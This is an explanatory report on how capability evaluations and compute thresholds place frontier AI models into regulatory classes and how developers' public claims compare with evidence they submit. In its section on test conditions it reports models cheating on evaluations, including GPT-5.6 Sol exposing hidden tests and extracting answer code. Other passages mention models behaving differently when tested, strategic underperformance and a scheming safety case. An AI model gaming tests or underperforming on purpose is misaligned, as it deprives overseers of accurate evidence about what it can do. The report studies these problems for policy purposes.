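# Capability Evaluations in the Regulation of Frontier AI: Classifying Models, and Matching Public Claims to Private Evidence

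## How a test result becomes a regulatory class

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models in use at the time. The newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Trained on vast amounts of text and other data, these models can write, program, reason about science and carry out long tasks with software tools. Some of the same abilities could help a person break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and developers cannot fully predict which of them a new model will have. Governments and developers therefore single out the most capable models for closer testing and tighter control, so someone must decide which models qualify and on what evidence.

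Much of the evidence comes from capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do in a given field, such as hacking or weapons-related biology. Developers run their own, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States Department of Commerce and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also test models before release, by agreement with the developers. METR, a nonprofit research group, evaluates frontier models as well. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that CAISI, UK AISI and other partners had spent 5,000 hours probing the model for dangerous behaviour, as Rijo reports in *Explaining frontier model* (2026).

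A model placed in a stricter class may reach fewer customers, reach them later, and cost its developer more. Developers define many of these classes themselves. A class becomes regulatory when a law or government order attaches duties or restrictions to it.

### From a threat to a set of controls

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds and the controls each one triggers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three fields (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) against levels called "High" and "Critical". Google DeepMind's framework defines five "Critical Capability Levels". Companies use different terms, but they get from a concern to a control in much the same way, as the example of computer crime shows.

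The developer starts by choosing a threat, such as criminals with little training using a model to shut down a hospital's network. This choice matters because a threat left off the list has no threshold and triggers nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of company policies, faulted one developer for not adequately explaining why it had left out chemical, radiological and nuclear threats and autonomous AI research.

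Next the developer works out which ability would make the threat much more likely and sets a written capability threshold, the level of that ability at which stronger controls must apply. Thresholds are often stated in words rather than numbers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, covered models capable of "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though no test measures what counts as "substantially".

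Testers won't let a model attack a working hospital's network, so they use a substitute. For example, a team can build thirty practice networks with known weaknesses and score the model by how many it breaks into. The score depends partly on the model and partly on elicitation, the effort (prompts, tools, computing budget, extra training) that testers put into bringing out the model's full ability.

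Suppose the model gets into eleven of the thirty practice networks. Someone must then judge whether that result means the model substantially lowers the barrier. The answer depends on how closely the practice networks resemble real ones, what the criminals could have done without the model, and how much better the model might do after another month of the testers' work. If the answer remains unclear, the developer can make a precautionary classification, which places the model in the stricter class because the developer cannot rule out that it belongs there.

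The class then determines which controls apply, such as tighter security around the model's files, limits on who may use the model and filters on what users may ask. The developer reports the tests, risks and protective measures in a system card, a document it publishes with the model.

In this sequence the developer picks the threat, writes the threshold, runs at least some of the tests and judges the results. Outsiders may contribute results, but under a company's own framework they do not decide the class. California's government wants to take over some of this work. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

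### What a model can do and what users can get from it

Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get from a model: refusals that the developer trains into it, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) and restricted access. They leave the model's ability largely in place, so a model may be able to write a working attack program even if the public version declines every request for one.

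Testers can therefore measure a model's capability with the safeguards off, or leave them on and measure how well they hold against somebody trying to get past them. Executive Order 14110 kept the two apart in its legal definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that a model with the listed dangerous abilities fell within the order even if its developer gave it to users with technical safeguards in place. Such a rule makes sense because users find ways around refusals, a thief who copies the model's files can strip out the protections, and the developer's own staff may work with an unprotected version.

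The distinction also explains how a developer can describe a model as highly capable of harm and then release it without contradicting itself. The description is about the model alone, while the decision to release it also takes its safeguards into account. A claim such as "it cannot help anyone build a weapon" could be about the model alone or the model with its safeguards, and a reader has to find out which one is meant.

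### Showing a danger and ruling one out

One success is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability. A model that works its way from an employee's laptop to full control of a realistic practice network without human help has that ability, even if it fails later attempts. A failed test is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have had a clumsy prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing time. The tasks may also have been difficult in ways that real targets are not. To rule the danger out, testers have to exclude all of these other explanations, including the possibility that an elicitation method nobody has invented yet would reveal the ability.

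Statistics also limit what a test result can show. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, the usual 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is still about 3%, and that bound applies only to the task tested. At a 3% success rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts would expect about 30 successes.

In an inability argument, a developer reasons that a model is safe in some respect because it is too weak to do the harm in question. Google DeepMind made such an argument about scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developer does not share. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside team's review of it. Part of DeepMind's evidence came from tests of situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances. The reviewers judged that these tests moderately supported the narrow claim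 that current models do not reliably show the particular behaviours in the test set. The main disputes were over whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would carry over to real use. Two of the reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence with formal probabilities. They found the exercise informative but could not use its output directly, because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

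A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind argument, lists this as an open objection. It rates the objection as serious for the inability part of the argument but says it does not apply to the parts that rest on controls around the model. It also finds a strong case for dropping the inability part.

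This imbalance makes precautionary classification necessary. It also means that statements placing two models in the same class can rest on very different evidence. Testers may have watched one model perform a dangerous task, but only been unable to rule out that the other could. A developer who puts a model in a high class is therefore not necessarily claiming that it is dangerous.

### Why most laws count computation

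Most frontier AI laws define their scope by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) and used as a proxy for capability. Few set a threshold on test scores, even though the concern is what models can do. The European Union presumes that a model belongs in its strictest class above 10^25 FLOP, and California's frontier law starts at 10^26 FLOP.

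Timing is the main reason. A developer can calculate the size of a training run before it starts. For common designs, training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens thus needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations (FLOP). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) acknowledges that a rule tied to capabilities would be more direct, but notes that people often learn of a capability only after training, or even after deployment. A law that depends on test results therefore cannot easily govern the training itself.

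The other reason is that a FLOP count is hard to dispute, while a capability score depends on the tester. Two competent teams with different tools and budgets can report different scores for the same model. If the score alone decided whether the law applied, a developer could avoid the law by testing its model less thoroughly.

Some laws and proposals add a measure of the company's size, which is also easy to check. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's proposed federal rules would cover a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published an argument for regulating large companies instead of models. American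 law already takes this approach in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

The case against compute thresholds is that they become outdated. Compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk, so a legal threshold in FLOP is two steps removed from the risk it is meant to track. *Legal Considerations* gives the precedent of American export controls, which in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached that threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit itself became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years.

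A threshold set in training FLOP can cover too many models or too few. It covers too many as large training runs become routine. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of these definitions, notes that the first model crossed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 and that the research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable ones by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold can also miss capable models, because better methods produce the same ability with less training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how developers can distil a large model's abilities into a smaller one, or let a model compute for longer while it answers. The computation a model does while answering, called inference, can change what it can do without adding to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found none that attaches a duty to inference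 compute.

California's legislators faced the problems of covering too few models and covering too many while drafting SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered models above 10^26 FLOP and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024, so it would have included efficient newcomers. The final version replaced the performance clause with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which would have exempted cheaper models regardless of how much computation they used.

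*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) offers the best answer to these objections. It treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as tools for separate jobs, and it warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. On that view, a FLOP count determines who must test, and the test results inform the decision about controls. It is tolerable for the compute threshold to catch too many models, because the only consequence is some unnecessary testing. The real weakness is that nobody has to examine a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

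Without a numerical threshold, it can be unclear which models a law covers. Australia announced a planned law in November 2026 for "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", but according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has yet to specify which companies or models that covers.

### Two records of the same model

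Once a model is within a law's scope, its developer has to account for it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check companies' claims. Such arrangements add a second record to the one developers already create when they sell their products.

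The first record consists of public claims, which are what a developer says about a model in launches, marketing, interviews, essays or published reports. The second consists of submitted evidence, which is what a developer gives to a regulator, government tester or auditor, published or not. A system card can belong to both.

A developer's public claims can differ from its private evidence in two ways. It may boast in public while reporting modest results to a regulator, because impressive abilities attract customers and investors, and modest ones attract fewer controls. Or it may reassure the public while its private tests give cause for alarm, which deprives people outside the company of a warning they could have acted on. Public boasting does not by itself show a mismatch. *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times column, complains that AI companies have "endlessly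 bragged" about how easily their models find unknown software flaws. If those companies told government testers the same thing, their public and private accounts agree.

Many apparent contradictions disappear when a reader checks what each statement is about. Five questions do most of the work:

1. Do the statements concern the same model version? Developers often test an early version and release a later one under the same name.
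2. Do they assume the same safeguards?
3. Do they concern the same task, with the same tools and computing budget? Finding a flaw in a program is a much smaller job than taking over a defended network.
4. Do they use the same bar for success? One success in fifty attempts may count as "can do it" in a launch talk and as a failure in a formal test.
5. Do they speak of the same date? Testers can get more out of an unchanged model six months later, once they have better methods.

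If the answer to any of these questions is no, both statements may be true. The developer may still have misled someone, because a true statement can leave a false impression.

Suppose a fictional company, Tamarisk, reports to a government tester in May that its new model, with safeguards off, completed none of twelve simulated network attacks and falls below the company's threshold for cyber risk. In June its chief executive tells a conference that the model "finds security holes better than almost any human expert". Both statements can be true, although the company appears to claim more in public than in private. The May report covers an April version of the model, which Tamarisk trained for another month before release. The report covers complete attacks, while the executive was talking about spotting flaws in code. The executive's figures also counted a flaw as found if any of ten attempts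 found it, whereas the results in the report were based on a single attempt. The tester now has good reason to ask whether anyone repeated the twelve attacks on the version that customers received.

In a variant of this example, Tamarisk did repeat the twelve tests a week before the launch, with the same tools and rules and the safeguards off, and the release version completed five. The next day the company assured the tester that the release version could still complete none. The statement and the test result concern the same version, safeguards, task, bar and date, so the statement is false.

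## How test conditions change a capability score

The last Tamarisk example was easy to judge because the company had repeated the same tests in the same way. Results for real models are seldom so easy to compare. Testers decide how long a model may work, which software surrounds it, how many attempts it gets and what counts as a success. In several evaluations from 2026, other reasonable choices could have put the model on the other side of a threshold.

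### When the model cheats

METR summarises a model's ability on software tasks as a "50% time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. It does not mean how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes. To estimate the horizon, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then fits a curve to the success rates, which generally fall as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

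In June 2026, METR (2026) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model's trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

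The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | METR gave none |

The standard rule gives no credit for work the model did not do, but a model that took a shortcut might also have completed the task without it, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting the runs as successes credits GPT-5.6 Sol with long programming jobs it never completed, although finding a hidden answer is also a skill that matters to anyone worried about hacking.

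Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The far end of the curve is therefore poorly constrained, and the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Discarding these runs also raises the estimate if a model cheats mostly on tasks that it could not otherwise solve.

Suppose a law imposed stricter duties on models with a horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week. The duties would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol under the first treatment but would apply under either of the others. The first two intervals would not settle whether the model's horizon is above 40 hours, because the first extends up to that threshold and the second starts well below it.

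METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of its best rivals, and that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based that judgement on evidence from outside the test: other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

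More than one tester has found models cheating in evaluations. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported in July 2026 that every model AISI had tested for cheating had attempted it.

### The software around the model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the task to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls what information carries over from one step to the next. The effect of a harness is easiest to see in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from the ARC Prize Foundation. Its tasks are unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with them.

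GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI's staff because the same model had completed commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest moves. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

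GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, produced an even larger gap in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

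On this benchmark, the choice of harness affected scores more than reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize repeated the tests at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The lowest Provider Adapter score came from Astra with reasoning effort set to none.

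OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with a score of 99.9%. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer measure progress. ARC Prize called both of Astra's scores the best so far, but treats the Standard harness as the consistent way to compare developers. It also said it was not claiming Astra had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

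The five questions for comparing two statements show that Astra did not have the same tools and computing budget for both scores. ARC Prize published the scores on the same day and used the same scoring measure for both, and safeguards have little bearing on a puzzle game. "Saturates" is true of Astra with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness, where it missed more than a third of the possible score.

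The claim can still mislead. OpenAI's launch table set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used the company's own harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. The outlet admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

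Whether the higher or lower score is right depends on what the score is for. ARC Prize originally barred custom harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. The Decoder reports a test that supports this caution, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The objection applies less to OpenAI's settings because they are general features that aren't tailored to the games.

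The higher score is usually more relevant to a regulator worried about misuse. An attacker has no reason to keep to a minimal interface, and any developer who pays for access can use the features in OpenAI's adapter. The same effect appears with other companies' models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, then completed all the levels with a harness Nvidia built for it, according to The Next Web.

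Developers also have some choice over which run to publish. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication. One was GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a test of its ability to write attacks that exploit software flaws, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI does not sell, and the company said it was looking into reverting the change. The 5.5% score is the useful one for customers, but an OpenAI employee or someone who stole the model's files might be able to reach 11.5%.

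Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy attributed such revisions to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that model versions, harnesses and grading often change in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score, which would help whichever explanation is right.

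### Ten attempts at a network attack

Even with the model and the harness fixed, a score based on a small number of attempts can vary a lot by chance. UK AISI tests hacking ability on a practice network called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

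UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The April version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with the industrial equipment further in. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so the claim "Mythos Preview completes the attack 30% of the time" was out of date within weeks.

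A success rate from ten attempts is only a rough estimate. The Wilson interval is a standard way of calculating which true success rates are reasonably compatible with a small sample. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, this gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 successes in 10, it gives about 31% to 83%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and made under the same conditions.

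Suppose a regulator puts a model in a stricter class if it can complete the attack more than 50% of the time. This rule can be read in at least three ways. If the observed rate decides, only the May version goes in the stricter class, and the April version stays out. If the regulator, as a precaution, includes any model whose true rate might exceed 50%, both versions go in. If the regulator requires proof that the true rate is above 50%, neither goes in, because even 6 successes in 10 leave the lower limit at 31%.

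Chance alone can also produce a misleading result. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% will succeed three or fewer times in ten attempts about 17% of the time. The difference between the two versions could also be due to chance. If both had a true rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also solved the second network, which is further evidence that it really was better.

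More attempts would narrow the interval. With nine successes in 30, the rate is still 30%, but the interval is about 17% to 48%, which excludes the 50% threshold. But each attempt can be expensive. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and performance was still improving at that limit.

The small sample matters much less for the claim UK AISI made, which was that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody had given it access. A few successes are enough to show that, but they cannot show what the model would do against a well-defended network, because the practice network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A score can therefore be too low because of the token limit and too high because the target is easier than a real one.

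### Why a developer may gain from testing less

The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a model shows on a test and the ability it would show under full elicitation. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on hacking by AI, concludes that a developer's capability evaluation gives a lower bound on a model's ability, not an upper bound. It also notes that models can strategically underperform on capability tests.

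The effect of a larger token budget varies greatly from test to test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from UK AISI, gave models far larger token budgets than testers normally allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. Larger budgets added only about 0.3 points each on a software engineering test and a medical test.

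Results on the first two tests varied widely around their averages, and the mathematics result comes from just 12 problems. The study deliberately used simple, general methods, so a determined team might achieve more. On a set of hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models generally made better use of large token budgets, so a limit that a regulator fixes today could increasingly understate the abilities of new models.

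The harness can matter more than the budget. Changing it changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 25 points and Astra's by 37, though results on puzzle games may not carry over to tests of dangerous abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites older work by METR in which, on certain tasks, the elicitation method made more difference than the version of the model.

A model's score also rises with the number of attempts it is allowed. If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts and an 83% chance in five. Allowing a second attempt would therefore move it from below a 50% threshold to just above it. In practice the gain is often smaller, because a model fails some tasks on every attempt. OpenAI reports that on a test of working out how compiled programs function, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks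 in one attempt and 68.7% within four. An attacker who can retry without being noticed benefits from the higher success rate.

When a score decides a model's class, the developer has an incentive not to test thoroughly, because better testing costs more money and might bring restrictions on its product. A developer that wants to avoid the stricter class can lower the score without falsifying anything. It can use a generic harness, set a modest token limit, count only first attempts and skip the extra training that might bring out a hidden ability. Each choice can be reasonably justified, for example by cost or consistency with earlier tests, and the resulting score is accurate for those conditions.

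OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 suggests how a developer could under-test a model without intending to deceive. A score of 7.8% made the company look bad, so its staff studied the model's attempts, found the fault in the harness and published the correction. A low score on a test of biological weapons knowledge would be good news for a developer, so its staff would have less reason to look for a fault. This doesn't show that OpenAI has under-tested its models for dangerous abilities, and the company gave Astra its own highest cyber rating, "Critical". But any developer whose own tests determine its obligations has this incentive.

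Developers recognise that weak elicitation is a problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for proper elicitation, consistent test procedures and attention to statistical uncertainty in its account of current practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Company policies can be vaguer about how much effort is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer only 50% on this point. The developer's policy listed methods such as prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and tool use, but did not explain why they would match a real attacker's efforts.

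A regulator could ask for the test conditions along with the score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of computing budgets, and comparing models at the same budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not found the model's limit. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* proposes that developers publish their scores as lower bounds and disclose how they obtained them. The label "lower bound" would be misleading if the model had cheated to get the score, so testers would also need to check for cheating.

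A regulator could also compare those conditions with the ones behind the developer's advertised scores. If a company advertises coding scores obtained with retained reasoning, large budgets and several attempts, it should have to explain why its hacking tests used none of them. Rerunning the hacking tests under the same conditions as the coding tests would show how much the setup affected the hacking scores.

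Writing one set of test conditions into law would make scores comparable, but it could hide what the best models can do. In its own tests, UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter hacking tasks to track progress over time, and acknowledges that this understates their ability. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

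## How OpenAI and Anthropic classify their own models

In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in its highest class for hacking. Three months earlier, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos 5 out of its highest class for chemical and biological weapons but warned that the model could help a well-resourced attacker. Neither decision followed automatically from a test score.

### What the thresholds require

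In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical threshold when it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it.

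For hacking, a model counts as High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. It counts as Critical if it can write working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, using zero-day flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

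Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 defines both, and they cover much the same ground as OpenAI's levels:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | High: gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to obtain and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
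| Novel weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention | CB-2: replaces the scarce expertise that is the main barrier, so that a well-resourced team no longer needs a world-leading specialist |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions for known weapons are similar. For novel weapons, OpenAI asks whether an expert could succeed with the model's help, while Anthropic asks whether a team using the model could succeed without an expert.

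Each company also chooses which scores count as a warning sign. Both use a virology test from SecureBio, a nonprofit research group, on which human experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic treats a score at that average as notable, while OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate for an expert at the 80th percentile. Mythos 5 scored 56% and Astra 55.8%, so both models exceeded both thresholds.

It can matter more on harder tests. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied both developers with tests of whether a model can predict which altered virus shells will assemble properly. Anthropic's threshold is the performance of ESM-2, an openly available protein model, and every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 has beaten it. OpenAI set a preliminary threshold of 0.600 on a scale where ESM-2 scores 0.288. Astra scored 0.528, far above ESM-2 but below OpenAI's threshold. The two companies' scores are not comparable,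 because OpenAI gave its model 5,000 labelled examples and Anthropic gave none for the sequences being tested. Even so, a model can pass Anthropic's threshold by a wide margin and still miss OpenAI's.

Both companies make the final decision internally. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and recommends a decision. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the decision.

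### High as a precaution

OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its coming models might reach High in biology. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with software tools, and rated it High, as Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution.

Astra's biology rating, 14 months later, has the same character. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company looked mainly at four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, on the theory that hands-on skill is what novices lack most:

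| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refuses some dangerous questions that it might be able to answer, so in the last column OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer to get an upper limit on the model's ability. On the 60-question test of unwritten know-how, this adds the equivalent of 16 correct answers and turns a fail into a pass, which raises the number of tests passed from two to three. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests are close to saturated. It concluded that Astra should "precautionarily" be classified as High and that further laboratory studies might change the result.

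OpenAI could have reduced this uncertainty by testing a version of Astra that almost never refuses, to see how many of those 16 questions it could answer. Its framework calls for capability tests on such a version, and OpenAI used one in several of its tests for the Critical level in biology. The adjustment at least errs toward the stricter class.

### Astra's Critical rating for hacking

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, making it the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later.

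Astra's benchmark results were impressive but hard to interpret. ExploitBench asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, but some of the flaws may have been in its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two zero-day flaws that were not part of the test.

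The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in OpenAI's laboratory. Human experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the job). It broke out of a browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

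These results show that Astra can work alone, but they are weaker evidence of how many systems it can defeat. The Critical level requires success against "many" hardened systems without human help, and OpenAI's account of its expert-led tests describes one browser and one operating system. One successful browser attack would have fitted the lower High level, since in December 2025 OpenAI had described High models as able to develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems.

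The outside testing firm Irregular provided broader but more mixed evidence. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, including zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet, which may explain part of the difference. "Hardened" and "fully hardened" may also describe different levels of protection. A stricter reading of "many" could have left Astra at High, but OpenAI chose the reading that brought heavier controls.

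OpenAI introduced some of those controls in August, before the finding. It encrypted Astra's files, isolated its test environments and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. It also monitored every use of Astra with software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that if the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers.

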